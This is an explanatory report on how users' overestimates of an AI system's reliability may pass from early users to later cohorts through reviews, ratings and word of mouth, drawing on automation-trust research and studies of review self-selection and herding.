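# How inflated trust in AI systems passes from earlier users to later ones, and whether it grows

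## What inflated trust is and how it could pass from user to user

Users' trust in an AI system is inflated when they believe it is right more often than it is. Most people start using a system after others have tried it and talked about it, so a mistaken belief among early users can become the starting belief of later ones. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about misplaced trust in automation since the 1980s, but they have paid much less attention to how that trust passes from one group of users to the next.

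An imaginary tool answers questions about tax rules and gets 70% of them right. Its first users try a few questions, like the fluent answers, and conclude that the tool is right 90% of the time. Some of them post reviews saying it is hardly ever wrong. A newcomer reads these reviews and expects about ten wrong answers in every hundred, but she will get about thirty. If she checks one answer in ten at random, she will catch about three of the thirty, act on the other twenty-seven, and then write a review of her own.

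### Terms

Studies of trust in AI often don't define trust. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, examined 23 articles and found that only seven defined it. Eight more discussed the concept without defining it, and the remaining eight did neither. The rest of this report uses the definitions below.

| Term | Meaning | In the tax example |
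|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the system's output is right on a stated kind of task | 70% of tax questions |
| Trust | A user's belief about how reliable the system is | 90% among the first users |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | Filing a return on the strength of an answer |
| Trust error | Believed reliability minus actual reliability, in percentage points; a positive figure means inflated trust | 90 − 70 = +20 points |
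| Calibration | Agreement between trust and actual reliability | A user who believes 70% |
| Initial trust | The trust a person has before using the system | The newcomer's belief after the reviews and before her first question |
| Cohort | The people who begin using a system in the same period | Everyone who starts in January |

Trust in this sense is narrower than in much of the literature. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the review that later work most often builds on, treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a machine inform the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if time and circumstances allow. They also hold that trust is largely a feeling. Defining trust as a belief leaves out the feeling but gives a number that one can subtract from a measured reliability, which one cannot do with a score on an attitude scale.

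In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) use "initial trust" to mean the trust of someone who knows of a system but has not used it, and who therefore relies on general disposition and on what others report. Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022), in *Why do users trust algorithms?*, also include a user's early interactions. The stricter meaning is more useful here because it separates what people inherit from what they find out for themselves.

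Trust and reliance can come apart completely. In interviews and observations of this kind the gap is easy to miss, but *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*

Students in a 2026 study relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They used it because it was always available and would not judge them. With human experts, they showed the opposite pattern, trusting their competence more but relying on them less. New users can see how much earlier users rely on AI, but they have to guess how much those users trust it. If they take heavy use as a sign of quality, they may credit earlier users with a confidence they never had. Researchers face the same limit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of chatbot conversations reveal little about users' private beliefs.

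Over-reliance means acting on output that is wrong. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, call this overtrust, whereas Lee and See use that word only for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. Over-reliance and excessive trust do not always occur together. A perfectly calibrated user of the tax tool who accepts every answer still acts on thirty wrong ones per hundred, and a user with greatly inflated trust does little damage if office rules make her check everything.

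### The chain from first users to newcomers

For inflated trust to pass from user to user in the way the example suggests, four things have to happen:

1. The first users believe that the system is more reliable than it is.
2. What they pass on, through reviews, scores, conversation or the press, keeps the error or enlarges it.
3. Newcomers take the result as their starting belief.
4. The newcomers' own use of the system does not remove the error.

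The newcomers then become the early users the next cohort learns from. The process weakens if reviewers describe failures candidly, or if newcomers ignore reviews or learn within a week of use that they trusted the system too much.

Newcomers can end up with inflated trust even when the first users were right. Suppose the first users of the tax tool asked only simple questions and correctly believed that it scored 90% on them. A newcomer with harder questions, on which the tool scores 70%, reads their reviews and overestimates it by 20 points, an error that no earlier user made. Lee and See describe the underlying weakness as low functional specificity, meaning that a person trusts the system as a whole without distinguishing between its functions. They add that learning about a system from others depends on the ability to relate their situations to one's own. Anyone assessing a real system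 therefore needs to check more than whether its first users were well calibrated.

Older work on automation makes parts of the chain plausible. Lee and See report an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) on warning signals. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowdown. Incorrect hearsay changed how people behaved, although the experiment used a simple alarm and the result is about response times, not stated beliefs.

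The evidence is mixed on whether using a system corrects inflated trust in it. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor a machine less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Inflated trust can also survive by chance. If users each check ten random answers from a tool that is right 70% of the time, about 15% of them will find at most one mistake, as they would expect from a tool that is right 90% of the time. But Cabiddu and colleagues cite findings that trust in chatbots tends to start high and then fall as people discover that the technology doesn't meet their expectations.

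No published experiment appears to have tested the whole chain, in which trust in an AI system passes through successive generations of users. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes the closest design, an experiment on whether people hand down a skill, in this case a counterintuitive strategy that an AI system found. The first generation of participants solved six network puzzles alone. Members of later generations solved two alone, then chose a demonstrator from the previous generation and learned from that person's solutions. They also wrote down their own strategies. The researchers measured performance and the content of those strategies. A test of inherited trust could use the same structure, with participants passing on reviews instead of solutions and researchers measuring estimates of reliability instead of scores.

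For now, the case has to rest on studies of individual steps. In a study with 110 participants and a pet-feeding robot, for instance, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach compared how people's own experience and the robot's reputation, based on others' experience, contribute to overtrust. Such studies can show that each step is possible, but not how much error remains after all the steps in sequence.

### Growing, persisting and fading

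If trust passes along the chain, the error can develop in three ways, depending on the carry-over factor, which is the share of one cohort's trust error that reappears in the next. The figures below are invented and start from the 20-point error in the tax example.

| Outcome | Carry-over factor | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 | Cohort 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error grows | 1.2 | 20 | 24 | 28.8 | 30 |
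| The error persists | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The error fades | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If a tool is right 70% of the time, inflated trust stops growing at 30 points, because nobody can believe that a tool is right more than 100% of the time. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, the limit is 5 points. Inflated trust can persist even when the factor is below 1. If newcomers inherit half of the old error and each cohort adds some of its own, the total settles at a level that can be calculated with a short equation.

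Several other changes look like growth in inflated trust. For example, if the number of users doubles every few months and each new cohort is 20 points too confident, the number of people with inflated trust also doubles, and the harm may double with it. But the average error has not changed, so a remedy aimed at an escalating process would miss the cause.

An error can also persist without being inherited. Two cohorts may see the same advertisements and the same fluent output, and each may arrive at 90% independently. Showing inheritance requires a comparison with similar newcomers who did not hear what the earlier users thought.

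Finally, a tool's reliability can change. If the developer improves the tax tool from 70% to 85% while its reputation stays at 90%, the trust error shrinks from 20 points to 5, even though users have learned nothing new about the tool. A reputation earned by one version can also carry over to a less reliable successor.

### Origins in research on automation

These ideas grew out of work on cockpits, control rooms and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could help, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, which can cause both misuse and disuse.

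Lee and See connected misuse and disuse to trust with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the automation's capability, and the vertical axis shows the user's trust. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse. If both axes are percentages of correct output, the trust error is the vertical distance from the diagonal. Their wider model includes reputation and gossip as influences on what people believe about a system.

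Hoff and Bashir (2015) specified more exactly where reputation fits into trust. *Assessing Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) summarises their scheme as three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Its initial part exists before use, and its dynamic part changes with the system's performance during use. Reputation belongs to the initial part, along with experience with similar technology and understanding of the system. The scheme describes a single person, and the four-link chain extends it to many users, so that what one learns during use becomes the reputation that informs another's initial trust.

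Reputation has a place in the scheme, but how much it affects trust is less certain. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 drivers in China and divided them into three groups by their view of the reputation of automated vehicles. Average initial trust was 4.66, 4.86 and 4.97 on a seven-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference by experience was much clearer, with an average of 5.25 for drivers who had experience with such vehicles and 4.32 for those who did not. The reputation question covered automated vehicles as a class, so the result is little evidence of how glowing reviews affect trust in a particular product. Cabiddu and colleagues expect the influence of other people to matter most after a user has gained experience, not at the start.

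A reputation can also be lower than users' own opinion of a product. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey, found this for Anthropic's Claude, while the reputations of longer-established assistants roughly matched or exceeded their users' experience. Respondents ranked providers against each other, so the results don't show how often any of the assistants is right.

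### What errors in either direction cost

Inflated trust causes harm by leading people to skip checks. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that radiologists can read scans less well when they rely too much on software that marks suspicious areas. It also cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily.

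Unchecked AI errors can also reach other people in law and programming. A lawyer who does not look up the citations in an AI-drafted brief can present a non-existent case to a judge, and a programmer who accepts a flawed AI-written function without review can pass the flaw on to every program that uses it. An AI system's shared reputation may make this worse, because colleagues with the same inflated trust will tend to skip the same checks, and then nobody finds the errors that would correct their belief.

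Too little trust also does harm. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Wong and colleagues describe clinicians who receive so many unspecific alerts that they override medication warnings, including some that matter. Low trust may also be harder to correct. A person who trusts a system too much keeps using it and will run into some of its mistakes, but someone put off by its bad reputation never sees the correct answers that would change her mind.

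## Measuring whether the first users trust the system too much

To find the trust error, an assessor needs to know how often the system is right and how often its users think it is right. Surveys of AI users often collect ratings of a system without measuring its reliability. Someone assessing a particular system will usually have to collect both measurements, which takes five steps.

1. **Fix the task.** Choose one kind of task that early users really bring to the system, and note the version and settings. "Yes-or-no questions about tax rules" is specific enough to score, but "tax help" is not.
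2. **Measure reliability.** Run a random sample of such tasks through the system and have someone qualified mark the outputs. If a tool gets 70% of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Decide beforehand how to count refusals to answer.
3. **Ask users for a success rate.** A suitable question is "Out of 100 questions like these, how many would the tool get right?" Ask at about the time when users post reviews, since that is the belief they pass on. Also note how long each person has used the system, because a helpful track record makes an AI adviser more persuasive, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found.
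4. **Subtract.** Keep each person's error as well as the average. If half the users of a 70% tool say 95% and the other half say 45%, the average error is zero, yet half of them trust the tool far too much.
5. **Record what users do with wrong outputs.** Give them tasks that include some wrong outputs, and count how many of those they accept.

### Questionnaires, stated accuracy and behaviour

The usual questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree that a system is competent or dependable. It is quick, but the ratings may have little to do with how well the system performs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' behavior.

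Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a reliance questionnaire followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people accept good advice and reject bad. A user may rate a system highly just because it agrees with her.

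The link between stated trust and reliance is clearer when users are asked about their trust repeatedly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 cases each. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI assistant's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When their first diagnosis differed from the assistant's, they switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. However, the assistant was simulated, and early users of a real product often don't find out which answers were right.

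Behaviour alone can't reveal the trust error either, since people can rely on a system without overrating it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that accepting everything may even be the best policy if the AI is more accurate than the person and its errors follow no pattern people could spot. Step 5 therefore measures how exposed users are to the system's mistakes, and only step 4 measures what they believe.

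### Relative reliance on AI and on oneself

A count of accepted errors also leaves open whether the AI made any difference, since the user might have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record the user's answer before and after the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer already matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whom the user relied on. Two rates describe the rest, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets both out as fractions:

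- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user ends up right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user ends up right.

In the invented example below, a user answers 100 yes-or-no tax questions, sees the answers of a tool that is right 70% of the time, and then answers the questions again.

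| User's first answer | Tool's answer | Questions | User's final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 35 | Switches on 28, keeps her own on 7 | RAIR = 28/35 = 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps her own on 6, switches on 9 | RSR = 6/15 = 40% |
| Right | Right | 35 | Keeps all 35 | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Keeps all 15 | Left out |

She accepts 24 of the tool's 30 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%. She had already made the same mistake on 15 of those 24 questions, so she switched from a right answer to a wrong one only nine times. Her final score is 69, compared with 50 without help and 70 if she had copied the tool every time. Copying everything would have given her a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, which is why neither rate is very informative on its own.

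Two simpler measures can mislead because they don't depend on whether the system's answers are right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer. In the example these are 87% and 74%, and both would be the same even if more of the user's switches had been mistakes.

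Rates of over-reliance differ greatly between experiments. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) corrected wrong AI advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They failed to correct about six wrong recommendations in ten, a far higher share than the doctors accepted even when the doctors' trust was high. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers and seven used simulated AI. An assessor can't simply apply a rate from these experiments to a product whose first users are, say, accountants.

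### How far people overestimate language models

The most direct measurement for language models comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and rated how likely the answer was to be right. Across the two main experiments, 301 people rated 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of all three models.

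The researchers measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the ratings into bins by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, ignored its sign, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (ratings in bin ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

They also computed the ECE of each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Users normally don't see this probability.

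| Model | Accuracy on the questions shown | Accuracy on the larger question set | ECE of people's ratings | ECE of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 0.264 | 0.104 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 51% | 0.291 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 85% | 0.165 | 0.141 |

An ECE of 0.264 means that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. Because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out in the ECE, it is an upper limit on the average trust error. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the mismatch came from overestimation.

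Part of the measured overtrust may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so hard ones were overrepresented. Someone who expected GPT-4o mini to get 85% of trivia questions right would have been correct about the larger set, but would look 22 points too trusting on the questions shown. Question choice can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was almost the same on both sets and whose answers people misjudged most.

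People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People lowered their ratings when an explanation began with "I am not sure". But longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them spot errors, so a first user who sees long, fluent answers may trust the system too much.

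These results describe people judging single answers, mostly on subjects they didn't know well. The researchers told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and when participants overruled the model on exam questions, they scored 33% and the model scored 39%. The experiments show that people can overestimate a language model by a wide margin, but the models are long out of date, so the size of the error won't apply to current systems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and *Adjust for Trust* are newer, but they record behaviour or trust scores, so they don't provide an updated figure.

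### Enthusiasts, experts or both

Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026), in *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, surveyed 344 people who used ChatGPT at least once a month. The survey took place in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers sought out people who could program, and the sample was young and almost two-thirds male. They sorted respondents into four types by their answers on seven-point scales.

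| Type | Share of sample | Utilitarian value | Trust in AI | Self-rated AI knowledge | Use ChatGPT more than once a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Enthusiasts | 25.6% | 6.08 | 5.28 | 5.1 | 71.6% |
| Naïve Pragmatists | 20.6% | 5.81 | 4.40 | 4.5 | 59.2% |
| Cautious Adopters | 35.5% | 5.32 | 4.26 | 4.5 | 42.6% |
| Reserved Explorers | 18.3% | 4.37 | 3.28 | 3.9 | 33.3% |

The column headed "Trust in AI" mostly covers honesty, fairness and goodwill. "Utilitarian value" is closer to trust as defined here, because it includes statements about whether ChatGPT is competent and does its tasks well. Even the Reserved Explorers scored above the midpoint of 4 on this measure. But nobody measured how often ChatGPT was right for these people, so we can't tell from the scores whether their trust was inflated.

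The most enthusiastic group also rated its own knowledge of AI highest. It made up a quarter of respondents, while the two less convinced groups together made up more than half. Gerling and colleagues expect the enthusiasts to promote AI at work and in daily life, so newcomers could hear a more favourable view of AI than the average early user holds. Only repeated surveys of the population can show whether later cohorts differ.

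People who know more do not consistently trust AI more or less. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who said they understood how language models work gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among the rest. The early adopters showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because people who call themselves knowledgeable about AI are often just enthusiastic about it. Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent users (3.43 against 2.85), though trusting it may also lead people to use it more. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew a subject well judged GPT-3.5's answers on it about as badly as everyone else, with an expected calibration error of 0.289 against 0.292.

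Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed more magical to them and filled them with awe. The link reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. Most of the studies tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate their own. One study found that knowing less went with greater willingness among 234 undergraduates deciding whether to use AI for their written assignments.

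Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, which is easy to mistake for trust. Tangermann, in *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*, reported their result under the headline claim that the more people learn about AI, the less they trust it. But people with more knowledge rated AI as more capable. A novice may be eager to use a tool that she rates lower than an expert does, in which case her trust error is smaller than the expert's. The study helps predict who will take up a system, but provides little evidence of how wrong they will be about it.

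Enthusiasm probably raises people's estimates of a system, but whether those estimates are too high depends on how good the system is. Expertise should help most when it lets people check the output. The doctors rejected most wrong diagnoses, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants could rarely improve on a model's answer, but the experiments differ too much for a firm comparison. An assessor can check whether expertise helps by giving early users a short test of their knowledge of the subject and reporting the trust error separately for high and low scorers. The sample should include people who have stopped using the system, because a survey of current users leaves out many who were disappointed.

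### Reliability that varies between tasks and models

The students in Edinburgh trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and much less for producing citations. They may have been well calibrated, since a system can be reliable at one task and poor at another. A single trust error for the whole chatbot would average across tasks and could hide a large error on the task that matters.

When models don't know an answer, some may also guess more often than others instead of declining. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 18 of the remaining 30 and declines 12, so about 80% of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses wrongly on three and declines 27, so about 96% are right. A user who expects 90% of the answers to be right trusts the first model too much, by about 10 percentage points, and the second too little, by about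 6.

Trust that was inflated for one model may be too low for its successor. Suppose the tax tool's accuracy rose from 70% to 95% in the next version. Users who still expected 90% would then trust it too little. An assessor should therefore ask which version each user has in mind, and measure the tool's reliability and users' estimates of it again after every major update.

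## Checking what reviews and word of mouth pass on

Measuring the first users' trust error doesn't show what newcomers hear about the system. Only people who chose to use a tool can review it, and many of them never write a review. Reviews can therefore make a tool look better than it is, even if every reviewer is honest and well calibrated.

### How truthful reviews can mislead

Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, trace the problem to self-selection bias, the distortion that arises because people who buy, use or review a product differ from those who don't. Fans of an author, for example, tend to buy her new book first and to like it more than the average reader would. Their model describes each person with two numbers:

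- x is how much she likes what she can see before buying, such as the author's name. Values run evenly from 0 to 1 across the population.
- q is the quality she finds after buying, which can differ from person to person.

She buys if x + τqᵉ − p is above zero, where qᵉ is the quality she expects, p is the price and τ is the weight she gives to quality. The correlation between x and q is ρ. If ρ is positive, people who like the look of a product also tend to find it better once they own it. Buyers then rate it as follows:

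average rating = average q in the population + k × (average x among buyers − 0.5)

where k = ρ × (standard deviation of q ÷ standard deviation of x)

The rating is unbiased only if ρ is zero or everyone buys. Later buyers in the model take the average of all earlier ratings as the quality they can expect for themselves, without correcting for the bias.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tax tool gets a share q of a person's own questions right, and that q averages 70% across everyone who might use it. People who find the tool appealing at first sight tend to have simpler questions, so k is 0.4. τ is 1, p is 1.1, and people expect 50% before any reviews appear. The same number of people consider the tool each month, and everyone who signs up posts an accurate review.

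| Month | Reliability people expect | Share who sign up | Reliability they find and report | Average of all reviews so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 72% | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 68% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 67% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

In the first month, only people with x above 0.6 sign up. Their average x is 0.8, so the tool gets 70 + 40 × 0.3 = 82% of their questions right. People who arrive in the second month expect the same accuracy. The least keen of those who sign up have an x of 0.28 and get right answers to 61% of their questions, 21 points below what they expected.

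Their reviews pull the average down, so a positive bias is largest at the start and then declines. In this example it doesn't vanish, because the least interested people never sign up or post a review. The average settles at about 76.7%.

If ρ is negative, ratings start too low and rise. Li and Hitt think this may happen with some commercial software, because its early adopters can be very sensitive to defects, while early buyers of games tend to forgive them. The direction of the bias in an AI tool's early ratings therefore depends on whether enthusiasts or demanding professionals adopt it first.

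### What happened to book ratings on Amazon

Li and Hitt tested the model on 135,485 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books published between January 2000 and February 2004. In the curve they fitted to all the books together, the average rating fell from about 4.3 stars towards 3.9, with half of that drop in about the first four and a half weeks. Ratings fell significantly for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for the rest. They were more likely to fall if the author had published many books before, as one would expect if fans buy first.

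The ratings were running averages, which drift towards their long-run level even if the first few reviews were good or bad only by luck. Luck alone would not make the whole sample start 0.4 stars too high, but reviews by authors' friends might. So Li and Hitt left out each book's first five reviews, and they got almost the same result.

Li and Hitt also looked for signs that readers had taken the early ratings at face value. For 427 books, the average rating dipped below its long-run level before it recovered, typically between the 6th and the 19th week. They attribute the dip to people who bought because of the early praise and were disappointed. They estimate that about 135 people per title made this mistake in the first six weeks.

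Sales also suggested that readers did not fully correct for the bias, since those who did would have ignored a temporary rise in a book's rating. Li and Hitt followed 1,290 of the books for 18 weeks in 2004 and estimated sales from Amazon's sales ranks. When a book's rating was temporarily 0.23 stars above its long-run level, it sold about 12% more copies. To get the same increase, a publisher would have had to cut the price of a $17.24 book by $4.71.

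This analysis had to use the long-run rating in place of true quality, because novels have no accuracy rate to measure. In the tax example, the long-run rating is itself almost 7 points too high. An assessor of an AI tool can check what reviewers report against a better benchmark, the tool's measured reliability.

### Who buys and who bothers to post

Two kinds of selection affect an average rating. Acquisition bias arises because people buy products they expect to like, as in Li and Hitt's model. Under-reporting bias arises because people with strong opinions post more often than people with moderate ones. *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) cites online experiments by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang as evidence for both.

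In one such experiment, every participant reviewed the same music CD, whether or not they would have bought it. Their ratings formed a single peak, while the CD's ratings on Amazon clustered at the extremes and had a significantly higher average. Shoppers try to correct for the two biases by looking at more than the average, but they only partly succeed.

Under-reporting by users with moderate opinions can inflate a rating even if delighted and angry users are equally likely to post. Suppose 30 of 100 users would give the tax tool five stars, 60 would give it three and 10 would give it one, an average of 3.4. If one in five of the delighted and angry users post, but only one in twenty of the others do, the site shows six five-star reviews, three three-star reviews and two one-star reviews, an average of 3.7.

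Real ratings look much like this. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia, in which many reviews were extreme and most were positive. Self-selection may inflate ratings more for niche products, as it does in the model in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications* (Chen, Li and Talluri, 2019). An assistant for one branch of tax law may therefore have a more inflated rating than a general chatbot that many people try.

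Word of mouth involves the same selection, and a newcomer usually hears from only a few people, but she often knows who they are. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2024) mentions a model in which customers avoid self-selection bias by reading only reviews from people of their own type. Listening to a colleague who asks the same sort of tax questions comes much closer to that than listening to an enthusiastic friend in another profession.

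### When readers can still learn the truth

A careful reader of reviews may be able to correct for selection in who buys. Acemoglu and colleagues give a simple example in which a product's reputation changes the share of buyers who like it, even though its quality stays the same. The product is low quality, and people's tastes are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Buyers with a taste of zero or more click "like". If the product has an excellent reputation, everyone buys it and half of them like it. If it has a terrible reputation, only people with a positive taste buy it, and all of them like it.

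Acemoglu and colleagues prove that readers nevertheless learn the true quality if three conditions hold:

- They see every earlier customer's decision and review, in order.
- They know how tastes vary in the population and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.
- The keenest customers would go on buying even if the product's reputation were very bad.

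Such readers can work out what each earlier customer believed, and therefore what kind of person was buying at the time. Most sites show a summary instead, such as the share of each star rating. Readers can still learn from a summary if some kind of review is always more common for good products than for bad ones, whoever buys them. Suppose a bad tool gets between 50% and 75% likes, depending on who uses it, and a good one gets between 80% and 95%. In the long run, the share of likes then shows whether a tool is good or bad. If the bad tool's range were 50% to 90%, a tool with 85% likes could be either.

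Sites may also show favourable reviews more often than unfavourable ones. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows that people who know how often each kind of decision is displayed can correct for this. For example, a reader who sees 72 good reviews and 12 bad ones might conclude that 86% of users were satisfied. If she knows the site displays 80% of good reviews and 20% of bad ones, she can divide by those rates to estimate that there were 90 good and 60 bad reviews, or 60% satisfied. But Zhao proves that arbitrarily small errors about the display rates can stop people from learning the truth, however many decisions they observe.

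Few people know such rates or reason this carefully, and Li and Hitt's sales data suggest that book buyers didn't. Biased ratings can still be useful for coarse judgements. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type exceeds 95%. But telling good sellers from bad is easier than estimating how often a tool is right. A reader may correctly conclude that the tax tool is among the better ones and still overestimate its accuracy by 20 points.

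### How early signals steer later ones

In the models above, reviewers report their own experience and ignore what others have posted. Experiments that manipulate early signals suggest that other people's posts also influence what reviewers report.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they wanted. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was in one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

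In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the group without counts. Which songs became popular also varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity, as many app stores do.

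*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment in the same kind of market, tested false information directly by reversing the songs' apparent popularity for 12,207 participants. For most songs, the falsely high or low counts became true over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Downloads show what people chose to try or keep, not how good they thought it was. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) came closer to measuring opinion. On a news site whose users vote comments up or down, they gave randomly chosen comments an artificial first vote. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. A planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Planted down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who seemed to want to correct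 them, and the corrections outweighed the damage.

The planted vote could have changed later votes by attracting more enthusiastic voters or by changing people's minds. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence that it attracted more enthusiastic voters, and concluded that changed opinions explained at least part of the effect.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a similar experiment on the social news site Reddit, with different results. Planted up-votes raised the final rating of posts by 11% but had no such effect on comments. Planted down-votes lowered the rating of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so users did not correct for them. Early votes seem to matter on both sites, but whether people copy or correct criticism probably depends on who uses the site and what they are rating.

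Muchnik and colleagues also found that up-votes led to more up-votes under stories about politics, culture and business, but not under stories about IT or economics. The voters were judging comments on news stories, not products they had used, so the IT result is weak evidence that people judge AI tools independently. People may also copy less when they can check an answer than when they judge a song or a joke. Repeated copying can lead to an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own knowledge.

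### Why a bad first review can last for years

A first review can have a lasting effect even if nobody copies anyone's opinion, because it influences who buys. In *The Fateful First Consumer Review*, Park, Shin and Xie (2021) compared identical products on two shopping sites to avoid the main difficulty in studying first reviews, which is that better products are more likely to get good ones. Their main sample was 177 vacuum cleaner models with at least one review on both Amazon and Best Buy in January 2015. More than 30% of the models had a positive first review on one site and a negative one on the other.

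In an interview in the Darla Moore School of Business' *Faculty research*, Park says that products with a negative first review had an average rating 0.29 stars lower after a year. They also had 15 fewer reviews after six months and 36 fewer after a year. The rating gap shrank over time while the gap in the number of reviews grew, and both remained after three years. The researchers found the same pattern for toasters and digital cameras, and when they compared Amazon's American and Canadian sites.

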